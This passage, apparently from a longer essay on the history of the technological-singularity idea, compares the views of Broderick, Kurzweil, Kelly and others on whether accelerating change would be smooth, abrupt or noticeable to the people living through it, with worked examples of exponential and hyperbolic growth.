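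### Broderick's Spike

The Australian writer Damien Broderick had published a book about the singularity in 1997, titled *The Spike* after the shape of the curve of technological progress on a graph. In his comment for Hanson, he said nobody would be "hurled headlong" into it within the next few years or even the next decade, because the curve would steepen only later. He expected most people to experience a "slow dawning" of new expectations as their lives grew longer.

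The later edition is more dramatic. Broderick (2001) writes in *Excerpts from The Spike* that the higher you rise on the curve, the faster it climbs ahead of you, so you can never catch up. This is equally true at every date on an exponential, so it does not single out any moment as the spike. Broderick also had doubts about such curves, and gave the supposed curve of scientific progress towards the singularity a provisional five on a scale of bogusness from one to ten, where ten meant a flat Earth.

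He also reported a model by Daniel Clemmensen in which the spike occurs at a definite point. The model treats inventions such as printing as thresholds. Progress is exponential between thresholds and faster after each one, until people cross a threshold that lets them produce more in quick succession. Clemmensen accepted that this was not a mathematical singularity, but thought progress would speed up so quickly that there would be "no effective difference". He also said the mathematics was only an analogy, so the model illustrates how continuous change could feel like a jump but is not evidence that one is coming.

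In *Terrible Angels*, Broderick (2012) contrasted a century of futurist dreams with a present of broken power plants and retired space shuttles. He suggested that this "dull headache reality" might be a blip on a curve that was still remaking the future.

### People who would barely notice

In a two-paragraph comment, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford said he expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity. If a small fraction moved out of sight, he wrote, the rest "will barely be aware anyway". This is the collection's most direct claim that life would be unremarkable, at least for those left behind.

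Benford also said that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, meaning that nothing works perfectly, and that breakdowns and power failures would slow the departing group. Adding friction to the equation in this way can remove the infinity but leave most of the surge. For example, a quantity that grows at a rate proportional to its square might go from 1 to infinity in ten years. If friction removes 1 per cent of that growth at the start, half when the quantity reaches 50, and all of it at 100, the quantity can never pass 100, but it takes about nine years to rise from 1 to 10 and only one more to reach 50.

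He was less consistent about the bystanders. He thought the departing group would have to protect itself from "outraged humanity", because envy is eternal, but people are not usually outraged by something they barely notice. Vinge disagreed with him only about contact between the two groups. Vinge thought the new beings would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on those who stayed behind.

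Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, gave a better reason why ordinary life might continue. Humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. Superintelligent machines might likewise occupy a niche that people had never wanted, and parts of human life would go on much as before. Vinge found this plausible, and added that people might mistake such a machine for a force of nature. But he warned that even if the best machines preferred the surface of a neutron star, there might still be "second and third rate superhumans" on Earth.

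Whether most people would be bystanders depends partly on how fast technology spreads. Sandberg argued that the gaps between people close if new technologies spread faster than they appear, and widen otherwise. His example was the mobile phone. Swedes nicknamed it the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when almost only the rich had one, but by 1998 it was common. Vinge imagined a "third world" scattered through every country, perhaps block by city block, with acute social strains, and people living that close to a singularity would surely know about it.

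### A horizon that belongs to the observer

Alexander Chislenko, who was modeling an economy of independent software agents, no longer expected a single moment when progress would become infinitely fast or break with the past. He had watched forecasters get excited about population, energy use, space travel, and then computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history seemed to lead up to whatever was growing fastest. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge agreed that forecasters did this, but thought computing power deserved special attention because it might lead to superhuman intelligence.

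Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon is relative to an observer, people can cross it at different points, and its position is "ever-elusive". He argued that modern civilisation depends on an interplay of ideas and institutions that nobody can model properly and most people have never tried to model. For those people, in his view, the singularity had already arrived. A future with more and smarter people and machines would look about as confusing to them as the present does, and would only change faster.

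Chislenko was therefore close to saying that the change would be unremarkable because most people could not follow it anyway. He offered no evidence about what people understood, and his argument moves too easily from one kind of ignorance to another. Someone who cannot explain the world economy may still know how to keep a job and what bread will cost next week. A change that made such practical knowledge useless would still be new to someone who had never understood the larger system.

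On the mailing list, Michael Lorrey extended the idea of a moving horizon. He argued that as people approach the singularity, they become more intelligent and see further ahead, so they always consider themselves human and place the superhuman in the future. In his view the singularity "will NEVER be reached". But he expected people to advance at different rates, so anyone who fell too many software generations behind would become obsolete, and groups in the same country might be unable to understand one another.

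Vinge accepted part of this. In a post that Finney and colleagues reproduce, he agreed that "horizon" was the better word for what a person who became greater than human would see, and that people with enhanced minds "might take it in stride". He kept the word "singularity" because past horizons had been within reach of the flexible minds people already had, while he thought the coming change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also kept it because of his doubts about personal identity.

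### People who are not standing still

Sullivan originally wrote his contribution in answer to Yudkowsky, who held that superhuman "Powers" would be beyond human comprehension. Sullivan thought a singularity looked incomprehensible largely because people imagined watching it from a fixed position. Anyone who stands still while others advance will be bewildered, as hunter-gatherers were when they met industrial societies. "But at least some people aren't standing still", he wrote. The people causing the change, and those eagerly following their work, keep revising their understanding of the world. He found it implausible that even they would be unable to follow a singularity as it happened.

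Sullivan supported this with an argument from computing. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can perform any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He thought people could reason in much the same way. A superhuman mind might then differ from a human one as a computer with sixteen megabytes of memory differs from one with four kilobytes. It would be much more powerful, but an open-minded person could understand anything it thought, "given time and data". He admitted that he might never find out if he was wrong.

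The condition about time matters a great deal. Sullivan accepted that beings thinking a thousand times faster than people might "arise and swamp us all". If so, being able to follow the change in principle would be of little use to the people living through it, even if they started at the leading edge.

He believed that the rest of humanity could come along too, but "possibly not without an educational transcend". He had learned algebra at ten and calculus at thirteen without feeling especially gifted, and remembered with horror the years his school spent repeating arithmetic and ancient history. He could imagine a singularity happening already, just because schools taught students so badly. On this view, whether people can follow a change depends on what they have had the chance to learn as well as on the speed of the change.

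Sullivan also thought that life could change even if a growth chart looked undramatic. He imagined human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist recorded only a modest rise in national income.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted More's word "surge" in 2002. When the two discussed the moving horizon, he predicted, much as Sullivan had, that people would enhance themselves by joining with technology, so changes they could not follow now might be understandable when they came. He thought the changes would always make sense to "someone", though that might be a superintelligence at the leading edge. More expected people to be at different stages of the transition at the same time, so the people who understood a change might not be the ones who had to live with it.

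## Ray Kurzweil: a continuous curve and people who merge with machines

Kurzweil could accept More's word "surge" because his theory already ruled out infinite growth. Before he took up forecasting, he was an inventor who developed music synthesizers and software that reads printed text. He thought most inventions failed because they were ready at the wrong time, so he began to chart how fast computers and other technologies were improving. He concluded that technology would follow a continuous curve through the singularity, and that people could keep up by merging with their machines.

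### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. People use each generation of tools to build the next, so progress speeds up. For example, engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By the time he wrote, they were designing new computers on existing ones, which worked out many of the details.

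The 2002 exchange between More and Kurzweil includes a small mathematical model of this. In it, computing power V is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, so V = aW. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so W′ = bV. Together these give W′ = abW, which is exponential growth, the case φ = 1 in Sandberg's equation.

Growth stays finite in Kurzweil's model because of the first assumption, which he chose. If each addition to knowledge multiplied computing power instead of adding to it, V would equal e^W. With W′ = V, the solution would then be V = 1/(T − t), the hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. A fairly small change to the model would therefore remove its finite growth.

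He described a second feedback, in which people spend more on improving computers as computers become more useful, so the growth rate itself rises. By his figures, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by about 2000. He calls this double exponential growth. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, as a hyperbola's does, but the quantity is finite at every date.

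No single technology can grow like this for long. Kurzweil writes that each method follows an S-curve, which levels off as engineers exhaust its potential and money moves into possible replacements. In the 1950s engineers improved computers by shrinking their vacuum tubes, until they couldn't make the tubes any smaller without losing the vacuum. By then transistors were selling well in portable radios, and they went on to replace the tubes in computers.

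Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, counts five such methods in a century of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each new S-curve rises higher and faster than the last, so the series can follow an exponential.

Progress along a series of S-curves is uneven up close. People see it stall at the top of one curve and surge in the steep middle of the next. Kurzweil accepts that evolution has alternated between rapid change and relative stasis, though he insists that even the rapid changes were never instantaneous. The steady exponential appears only when we look across several methods at once, so we can infer little from it about how smooth any particular decade will be.

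*One Half of an Argument* is a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had asked whether Kurzweil chose points to fit the curve he wanted. Kurzweil answered that adding more machines only made the trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier really thought any calculator of 1901 gave better value than the computers of 2001. That comparison shows that computing improved enormously, but a straight line or a series of jumps would also fit it.

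Lanier also complained that software had not improved as hardware had. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. Over twenty-four years, those rates would multiply processors' price-performance by about 17 million and programmers' productivity by 16. Both curves are exponential, but someone whose work depended on programmers' productivity would experience a much smaller change. Kurzweil also accepted that transport had levelled off at the top of an S-curve, because people increasingly met the same needs by communicating. His claim is about information, and much of daily life also depends on other things.

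### Why people expect a straight line

Kurzweil argues that people fail to notice exponential progress because they hold an "intuitive linear" view of history, in which they expect change to continue at the pace they have experienced most recently. A short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so this works well enough from one year to the next. He recommends the "historical exponential" view, in which the pace itself keeps rising and a fifty-year forecast based on today's pace is far too low.

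Kurzweil thinks experts can be especially prone to this error because they know the present difficulties so well that they forget how much their tools will improve. His favourite example is the human genome. In 1990, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it were sceptical of a plan to finish in fifteen years.

Arithmetically, the plan works if output grows fast enough. Suppose the biochemists had doubled their yearly output every year from that start. After seven years, halfway through the project, they would have finished 1.3 per cent of the genome, and a sceptic who knew every figure could still have thought the project hopeless. They would have finished 82 per cent after thirteen years and the rest during the fourteenth.

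Kurzweil also tells a parable about a man who stays at home to keep lily pads from covering his lake. The pads double every few days, but for months he sees only tiny patches. With less than 1 per cent of the lake covered, he takes his family on holiday. Seven doublings later, the pads cover the whole lake and his fish are dead.

This illustrates well how continuous change can take somebody by surprise, but it does not support the idea that such change feels ordinary from the inside. The owner was surprised because he was away. If he had stayed, he would have seen the pads cover an eighth of the lake, then a quarter, then half, all within a couple of weeks.

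People can also expect too much from exponential growth. During the internet boom of 1997 to 2000, investors understood that growth was exponential but bid share prices far above what it could justify. Kurzweil says that internet use rose smoothly through both the boom and the crash, but an investor who lost his savings still experienced an abrupt break. Kurzweil's evidence about how people judge growth is mostly anecdotes like this one, though psychologists have studied the question in experiments.

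### An exponential has no knee

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that progress was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", which he defined as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. He wrote that growth turns explosive after that. But an exponential curve has no knee, because where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the chart.

His definition can be defended if the knee is the point at which people notice the growth. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, people who notice it once it grows by 1,000 units in a year will do so in the eleventh year. If they need growth of a million units, they will notice in the twenty-first. The quantity grows the same way in both cases. Kurzweil's second phrase is harder to defend, because an exponential's growth rate doesn't change when somebody notices it.

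In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises, but gradually. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the curve looks like an ordinary exponential on a linear chart, so it has no knee either.

Kurzweil's estimate for the twenty-first century raises the same difficulty. He expected the century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000, roughly a thousand times as much as the twentieth century. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which would give every century 1,024 times as much progress as the one before, so the estimate doesn't single out the present century. There is also no agreed measure of a year's progress, and he and Kelly later disagreed about his chart of historical milestones.

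A date can still be special if the growing quantity passes a fixed limit, as when spreading lily pads cover a whole lake. In a 2001 talk, Kurzweil predicted that machine intelligence would overtake the combined biological intelligence of humanity around 2030. If he is right, that date would matter because of the overtaking, even without a sudden change in how either grows.

### A rupture, but for whom?

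*The Singularity Is Near* describes the singularity as mathematically continuous, with "no discontinuity, no rupture" and growth rates that are extraordinarily large but finite. But to people as they are now, it looks like "an acute and abrupt break in the continuity of progress". Kurzweil attributes the appearance of a rupture to "unenhanced biological humanity". He says that unaided human intelligence will not be able to follow machines as they improve themselves.

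He did not expect this to happen overnight. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002), an online discussion with questions from the public, Yudkowsky asked why Kurzweil expected superintelligent AI in 2029 but no tear in human understanding until the 2040s. Kurzweil replied that the first machine to converse indistinguishably from a person would not transform history at once. People would first have to build many more such machines, and the machines would have to become truly superintelligent, combine with nanotechnology, and mature. This fits Vinge's later definition of a soft takeoff.

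Kurzweil has also given a much calmer account of the people who stay biological. A web page for the book's fifteenth anniversary, *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), reprints a talk that Edge published in March 2001. In the talk, he said these people "really won't notice" the singularity, except that machines would appear to be their "transcendent servants". He said that meeting every human need would take only a tiny fraction of the machines' mental effort, and that biological people would be unaware of much of the rest.

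It is hard to see how history could appear to rupture for people who barely notice anything. Perhaps Kurzweil meant that they would live comfortably and find the change unremarkable, even though machines were doing things they could not understand. This is rather like Vinge's picture of people who seem to be masters of godlike slaves. But then the rupture would show mainly in history books rather than in their lives.

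Their comfort would also depend on the machines' goodwill. The science-fiction editor Gardner Dozois, who hosted the 2002 chat, asked why superior beings would bother to serve anyone. Kurzweil answered that the machines would want to preserve their heritage, as people value things from the past, and that they would emerge from human civilisation, not from an alien invasion. Dozois replied that some people today care nothing for their heritage and don't like other people.

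Molly, a sceptical woman of 2004, voices the same worry in the book's invented dialogues. When the character Ray compares keeping biological humans to preserving the rainforest, she says this is just what she was afraid of.

### Joining the machines

Kurzweil proposes that people who want to keep up merge with the technology. He imagines robots the size of blood cells that travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with its neurons. In his account, biological intelligence stays at roughly its present capacity, while the machine part at least doubles every year. If the machine part began at 1 per cent of the biological part, it would be the larger of the two within seven years. After seventeen years, the biological part would supply less than a thousandth of the person's intelligence.

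He also answers critics who think progress must stop accelerating once it becomes too fast for humans. He says it need not slow down, because machines will take over more of the thinking. That may be right, but machines could do this without anybody merging with them, so continued acceleration would not ensure that people took part in it.

In the chat with Vinge, Kurzweil borrowed the black-hole comparison and said that a horizon looks different from inside. He said people who got there would see no rip in the fabric and would be able to keep up. He added in passing that they would have to merge with the technology to avoid being "crushed by it". Vinge agreed that how it looks depends on the observer and cited Moravec's remark about riding the curve.

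An audience member then asked whether people would notice the singularity, or whether life would "seem routine" until they found themselves on the other side. Kurzweil replied, "Life will appear progressively more exciting", and said he thought people could already feel the acceleration. So he did not claim that the singularity would be unremarkable, even for those who keep up.

He does think that people will get there by steps that look ordinary at the time. In the 2001 talk he said that thousands of small, conservative steps, rather than any single laboratory, would produce the changes he foresaw. Each step would be "just the next generation of some company's products", and a company that refused to take its next step would go out of business. This is a plausible account of how a society could change remarkably without ever deciding to. It also means that the people involved could understand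 every product launch and still have no practical way to stop the series.

When Dozois asked whether everyone could keep up, Kurzweil said that new technology starts out unaffordable, then becomes expensive, then cheap and finally free. He gave the mobile phone as an example. But if the best enhancements double in power every year and take ten years to become free, people who can't pay will always be using ones about a thousandth as powerful as the newest.

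Molly's more ordinary problem is that she already cannot keep up with everything coming at her. Ray tells her she will know the singularity is coming when she has a million emails in her inbox. George, a machine from 2048, offers to be her assistant and says she could understand what he is doing if she really wanted to, by enhancing herself. She isn't sure she wants to. Having an assistant answer her emails would make her life easier, but she would understand less of what was happening in it.

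Even a person who accepts every enhancement faces Vinge's old question about identity. Kurzweil holds that people are patterns, like the shape water makes as it flows round a rock, so they can persist while their material changes. In an essay on the anniversary page, he raises a problem for this view. He argues that a perfect copy of him would not be him, so making one and destroying the original would end his existence. Replacing him bit by bit would produce the same result, so it should end his existence too, yet his body replaces its own molecules all the time. He does not resolve the problem, so a smooth merger with machines might not preserve the person who began it.

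### Growth in the observer's own time

Kurzweil writes that scientists who thought a thousand times faster would experience a year as a millennium. In the dialogue, Timothy Leary says that subjective time would expand, and Ray agrees. A worked example, which is not Kurzweil's, shows how much this could change the view from inside.

If technology follows the hyperbola y = 1/(T − t), with t in years, and an observer's subjective time is s = −ln(T − t), where ln is the natural logarithm, then e^s = 1/(T − t), so y = e^s. Technology grows without bound as the calendar approaches T, but the observer sees a steady exponential with no special date. This is because her clock runs at a rate of 1/(T − t), which equals y, so she speeds up exactly as the technology does.

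One year before T, her clock and the calendar run at the same rate. From then on, the doublings of y go as follows:

| Doubling | By the calendar | By her clock |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 8.3 months |
| Second | 3 months | 8.3 months |
| Tenth | About 8.6 hours | 8.3 months |
| Twentieth | About 30 seconds | 8.3 months |

She never reaches T, because s grows without limit as t approaches T. Even so, technology becomes about 22,000 times more powerful in ten years by her clock. She may be able to follow that, but it would be odd if she found the change unremarkable.

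The result also depends on her speed of thought rising in exact proportion to y. If it rose only with the square root of y, she would experience two more years before y became infinite, so the singularity would again have a definite date in her own life. Even if her speed did keep pace with y, speed alone might not let her understand what Vinge called strong superhumanity.

Other people and physical processes would have to speed up with her. Once she thinks a million times faster than an unenhanced friend, a reply that takes him one second will seem to her to take more than eleven days, and an hour-long experiment will seem to last over a century.

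Kurzweil's own curve is not a hyperbola, and if the same calculation is applied to an ordinary exponential, progress would seem to slow drastically to the people living through it. If technology doubles every calendar year and people's thinking speeds up in proportion, the first doubling takes about 1.4 years of their subjective time, the second 2.9 and the tenth about 740. Under double exponential growth, progress would also seem to slow, but less severely. So if life is to become progressively more exciting, as Kurzweil told the chat, either people must speed up less than their technology does, or the excitement must come from something other than the pace of progress.

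People who don't speed up experience the doublings at the pace shown in the calendar column of the table. They include people who can't afford the enhancements, people for whom the enhancements don't work, and people who prefer to remain what Kurzweil calls MOSHs, or "Mostly Original Substrate Humans". For them the twentieth doubling takes half a minute, even if the pace seems steady to people who have sped up.

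### Kurzweil's later descriptions

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that he found it difficult, but not impossible, to see past the singularity's event horizon. He thought people could reason abstractly enough to say something meaningful about life after it. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that by 2045 people would be able to multiply their intelligence many millions of times, and that it was "very hard to imagine what that will be like". In his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he keeps 2029 as the date for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, and still expects people to take part by merging with AI.

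## Kevin Kelly: always near, never arriving, and seen only afterwards

Kurzweil had put a date on the singularity. Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge in 1995, argued in early 2006 that anyone who charted technological progress would find a singularity just ahead, whatever year they lived in. His essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*, appeared on his blog The Technium, named after his word for all technology considered as one system.

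Kelly agreed that something large was happening to the world, but he objected to the idea that it would come as a single event and rescue everyone who lived long enough to reach it. He compared that hope to the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to lift believers into heaven. He made two independent arguments that bear on whether a singularity would be smooth. The first is that exponential growth looks explosive from every date, so no date is the real singularity. The second is that people moving to a new level of organisation, as neurons do when they come to form a mind, cannot see that level until they have arrived.

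### A chart that counts down to the present

Kelly's main exhibit was a chart from *The Singularity Is Near* that Kurzweil called Countdown to Singularity. Each point is an event, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along either axis is a tenfold change.

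The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and complex cells, the next event, appeared two billion years later. The personal computer appeared about thirty years before the book, and the World Wide Web followed fourteen years later. In both cases, the gap between the two events was about half the time between the first event and Kurzweil's drawing of the chart.

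In *The Singularity*, a post for the Washington Monthly, Kevin Drum (2005) complained that the chart "cheats" because it stops about thirty years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum already believed that computers would match the human brain within about twenty years, but at forty-six he wanted to know why the singularity was still forty years away when the chart showed it as imminent.

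Kelly borrowed the extended chart, which seemed to show that the singularity was happening now, and claimed that it would have seemed so at almost any time. He argued that Benjamin Franklin would have reached the same conclusion if he had made the graph in 1800, as would people when radio was invented or the first cities appeared. (Franklin died in 1790, but someone else could have made the graph.) Drum had treated the line as a failed forecast, but Kelly made the much stronger claim that it was an illusion to which every generation is subject.

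### What a straight line means here

Kelly's explanation of the illusion contains a mistake. He wrote that exponential growth makes a perfectly straight line on a chart with two logarithmic scales, but the line is straight only when the vertical scale is logarithmic and the time scale is linear.

For example, a quantity that doubles every year is 2, 4, 16 and 256 times its original size after one, two, four and eight years. Those four dates are equally spaced on a logarithmic time scale, so the line would be straight only if the quantity grew by the same factor between each date and the next. It grows by factors of 2, 4 and 16, so the line curves upwards.

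A straight line on the Countdown chart means that the gaps between events shrink in proportion to the time left before the chart's end date. A hyperbola behaves this way, and it does single out a date. Suppose that six important events happened in 1200, 1600, 1800, 1900, 1950 and 1975. The table gives each gap as a share of the time left until each of three possible end dates. The points lie on a straight line, like Kurzweil's, only if that share stays the same.

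| Event | Years until the next event | Share of the time left until 1980 | Share of the time left until 2000 | Share of the time left until 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 400 | 51% | 50% | 48% |
| 1600 | 200 | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| 1800 | 100 | 56% | 50% | 43% |
| 1900 | 50 | 63% | 50% | 38% |
| 1950 | 25 | 83% | 50% | 31% |

The line flattens out if the chart ends in 1980, because the recent waits are then too long, and plunges if it ends in 2030, because they are too short. A chart of these events drawn in 1800 would not have shown a straight line either. The wait that began in 1200 takes up two-thirds of the time left until 1800, and the wait that began in 1600 takes up all of it. So Kelly was wrong to say that a straight line makes every date look like the brink.

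But the choice of end date noticeably affects only the recent part of the line. Moving it by two centuries changes the age of farming, about ten thousand years, by 2 per cent, and the age of life on Earth by a few millionths of a per cent. Most of Kurzweil's line would have looked the same if it had been drawn in 1800. Only the last few points would differ much between 1800 and 2005, and those depend most on what somebody decides to count as an event.

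### Recent events are easier to remember

To stay on its line until 2000, the invented series would need another important event in 1987, one each in 1994, 1997 and 1998, and two in 1999. An enthusiast could probably find them, since every year brings something that people call revolutionary, but a stricter compiler would reject most of these and the line would bend. The last event on Kurzweil's own chart is the World Wide Web, although continuing the pattern would have required another event of the same importance by about 1997.

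Kurzweil expected people to say that he had picked events to suit his argument, so he combined fifteen lists of key events, including ones from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He found the same trend with more scatter. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events on the lists into twenty-eight milestones and found much the same trend. These results are good evidence that Kurzweil's choices were not eccentric, but weaker evidence of acceleration, because the compilers all lived close to the present and may have shared a tendency to notice recent events.

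That tendency could produce the line by itself. Suppose one important event has happened every year, and people remember one in ten of the events from about a decade ago, one in a hundred from about a century ago, and one in a thousand from about a millennium ago. The events they list will be about ten years apart a decade ago, a hundred years apart a century ago, and a thousand years apart a millennium ago. The points will make a straight line even though important events have not become more frequent.

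People in 1800 with the same kind of memory would have drawn the same line down to 1800. This supports Kelly's conclusion better than his own argument does. It doesn't show that all acceleration is imaginary, since world population and the price of a calculation don't depend on what anyone remembers.

### Winston's sinking peaks

Kelly also applied his argument to ordinary charts, where the knee of an exponential curve moves with the edge of the chart. In an update to the essay, he credited Philip Winston, who had drawn this in a post called *The Singularity is Always Steep*. In Winston's first picture, the curve goes vertical in thirty years. Each time he extends the chart by ten years, the old peak sinks into the flat part and a new one appears at the edge. On a logarithmic scale, the steep part disappears. Kelly concluded that the singularity is always near, always now and always in the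 past, and that the idea is therefore "meaningless".

The charts rule out any singularity defined by how steep a curve looks, because extending a chart makes the old peak look smaller. The quantity at that peak doesn't change, though, so the charts don't show that every point on the curve matters equally to the people living at the time.

Kelly's argument also assumes that the growth is exponential. The computer scientist Ed Felten, another sceptic, made the same assumption in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He thought almost nothing in nature or human society grew faster than exponentially.

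Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in a comment under the post. He pointed out that the world's population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, then by 0.01, then 0.1, and then 1 per cent. At those rates it would double in about 69,000, 6,900, 690 and 70 years. Christiano did not expect growth to keep accelerating forever, but he thought most people would call it a singularity if growth rates rose much further. If he is right about the past, the growth rate itself rose between 1800 and 1950, so people in those two years were not at equivalent points on one exponential.

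### Kurzweil's reply

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that exponential growth is smooth and continuous, that it looks the same everywhere on the curve, and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he thought smooth growth could still be "explosive and transformative" once it reached a certain level.

His example was the Arpanet, the network from which the internet grew. When it went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later it went from 10 million nodes to 20 million, 40 million and 80 million. On a logarithmic chart the two periods look identical, but the second changed how a large part of the world lived.

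This is a good answer to Winston's pictures. The doublings had unequal effects because the number of people stayed roughly the same while the network grew. Seven more doublings from 80 million would give over ten billion nodes, more than one for every person alive. So the doublings that connect most of humanity have to fall within a fairly short run of years, and those years would stand out however the chart was scaled. They still don't amount to a single moment, since nobody could name the day the internet became important.

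Kurzweil called Drum's extension of the chart "utterly invalid". He had told Drum the same by email the previous September. He explained that a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot extend into the future, and that he had meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past. To make a forecast, he would plot time on a linear scale and the time between events on a logarithmic one, and he would first check that the technologies involved were not about to reach their limits.

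He was right about forecasting, but Drum had extended the line only across thirty years that had already passed, and world-changing inventions were not arriving weekly by the end of them. Kurzweil had also titled the chart Countdown to Singularity, which encourages readers to extend the line to zero.

The two men also disagreed about what the word "singularity" compares the future to. Kelly described it as a threshold in a black hole, beyond which no information can escape, and as a "disruption on the way to infinity". His description conflates the event horizon with the singularity at the centre.

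Kelly merged infinite growth with Vinge's wall, so he could take an argument against infinite growth as an argument against the whole idea of a singularity. But Vinge's wall is a limit on what people can foresee, and growth that stays finite might still carry them past it. Kelly also called the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us", which fits Chislenko's receding horizon well enough but not the horizon of a black hole, which a traveller can cross.

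Kurzweil replied that he meant a black hole's event horizon, so "discussions of infinity are not relevant". He still thought people could reason about what lay beyond it, and added that the faint radiation black holes are thought to emit might carry information from the inside. Kelly's confusion was partly understandable, because Kurzweil's book introduces the word "singularity" with a graph of 1/x, a hyperbola.

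Kelly also doubted that a mind able to imagine a greater intelligence must be able to build one, let alone one that could build a greater one still. A chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant, but it cannot make anything cleverer than itself. He thought people might be in the same position, or greater intelligence might have to evolve slowly. Kurzweil answered that chimpanzees fall just short of what technology requires, partly because their thumbs pivot in the wrong place, whereas people were already building working models of parts of their own brains.

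Kelly had suggested that if evolution counts as a kind of learning, intelligence has been improving itself without a break since life began. Kurzweil agreed that technology emerged smoothly from biology, but he expected the process to go into "hyper drive" once people could copy the brain's methods and run them on much faster machines. So he did not think billions of years of smooth development guaranteed that the next few decades would be gentle.

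### Neurons and a campfire

Kelly considered the argument about perception more important than the one about charts. He held that a shift to a new level is "completely imperceptible" from within and becomes visible only after it has happened. He wrote that a growing mind would look to a neuron like a slow, smooth gathering of more neurons. People likewise acquired language and writing without noticing that anything had changed.

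He illustrated this with a story he had heard from a friend. Some cavemen are sitting round a fire a hundred thousand years ago, chewing the last of their meat. One of them realises that they are talking and tries to get the others to see how extraordinary this is, but another asks whether he has finished his bone.

Kelly thought his own generation was in a similar position. Something new was gathering, and things would speed up, but the speed would only hide the real change, "a change in the rules of the game". Life would seem ordinary for the next hundred years, and certainly not cataclysmic. Then people would slowly recognise that they had acquired the means to see what had happened, and that they had done so some time before.

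Kelly claimed that the change would be continuous and unremarkable, and that people could not follow it while it was happening. Kurzweil agreed that the curve would be smooth, but he expected that people who merged with their machines would largely be able to follow the change.

Kelly's examples give his view little support. A neuron has no viewpoint, so it experiences neither a smooth journey nor a disruption. Unlike a neuron, people can count things, keep records and compare this year with last year. Nobody knows what the first speakers noticed, since they could not write it down. In the campfire story, somebody does notice. The others ignore him because they are more interested in the food, but under Kelly's theory, they would be unable to see what he means.

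The technology writer Esther Dyson offered Kelly another comparison. She said that people go through something like a singularity every morning when they wake up, because in a dream they are unaware that they could wake. That is usually true, but some people do realise that they are dreaming.

### Could anybody check?

Nobody living through the shift could test the full form of Kelly's claim. If daily life seemed ordinary, that would fit his theory and the absence of any shift equally well, and if it seemed to be racing ahead, he could say that the speed was hiding the real change. Kelly also wrote that the coming shift was "real", but it is hard to see how he knew this if nobody inside it can perceive it. If he had evidence, other people could examine it too, and the shift would not be completely imperceptible.

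Historians can check a similar claim about the past by looking for people who recognised a great change while living through it, and they do find some. Friedrich Engels wrote about an "industrial revolution" in England in 1845, when railways were still spreading and much of the world had no factories. His example does not show what most people understood, but it refutes the idea that such changes are invisible to everyone living through them.

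A commenter on Snarkmarket's *The Perpetual History of Covert Wonder*, a 2009 blog post about Kelly's essay, made a more modest claim, that people can tell changes are big deals only "from a distance, either in the future or the past". Up close, the commenter thought, the changes are too large and too gradual, and people are too busy. On this view, Vinge could have seen the singularity coming, and people living through it would miss it through ordinary inattention. Researchers could test that by asking people what they had noticed.

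Singularities may also be less obvious in retrospect than Kelly supposed. If they were obvious, people looking back should agree about when they happened. Kelly named language and writing, and Sullivan had added money and law. In an early 2026 Hacker News discussion of *The Singularity Is Always Near*, one reader placed the singularity in the late 1700s, when economic growth took off, and said that growth had felt normal ever since to the people living through it. Each of these was an enormous change, but which of them deserves the name seems to be a matter of taste.

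### Thinkism

In late 2008 Kelly gave a different reason to expect a slow transition. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly accepted that people would probably build machines smarter than themselves, but not that these machines would promptly cure ageing. He argued that thought alone cannot reveal how a cell ages. Somebody has to do the experiments, and a cell's metabolism goes at its own pace. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, quotes much of what he wrote.

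Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate an atom or a cell quickly, but researchers must still check the simulation against the real thing, which takes calendar time. Kelly therefore expected no instant discoveries in the first minute, hour, day or even year after such a machine appeared.

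This is close to More's argument for a surge, though there is no evidence that Kelly took the idea from him. It supports gradual change much better than the argument about the neuron does, because people can find out how long experiments take.

*Think Twice* replies that a superhuman researcher could run experiments faster, run many at once, waste less effort and choose better experiments. Perhaps it could learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser mind could from a thousand. In one study, half the people shown a forty-two-pixel portrait of Napoleon recognized him, so a mind well suited to a problem may need surprisingly little information.

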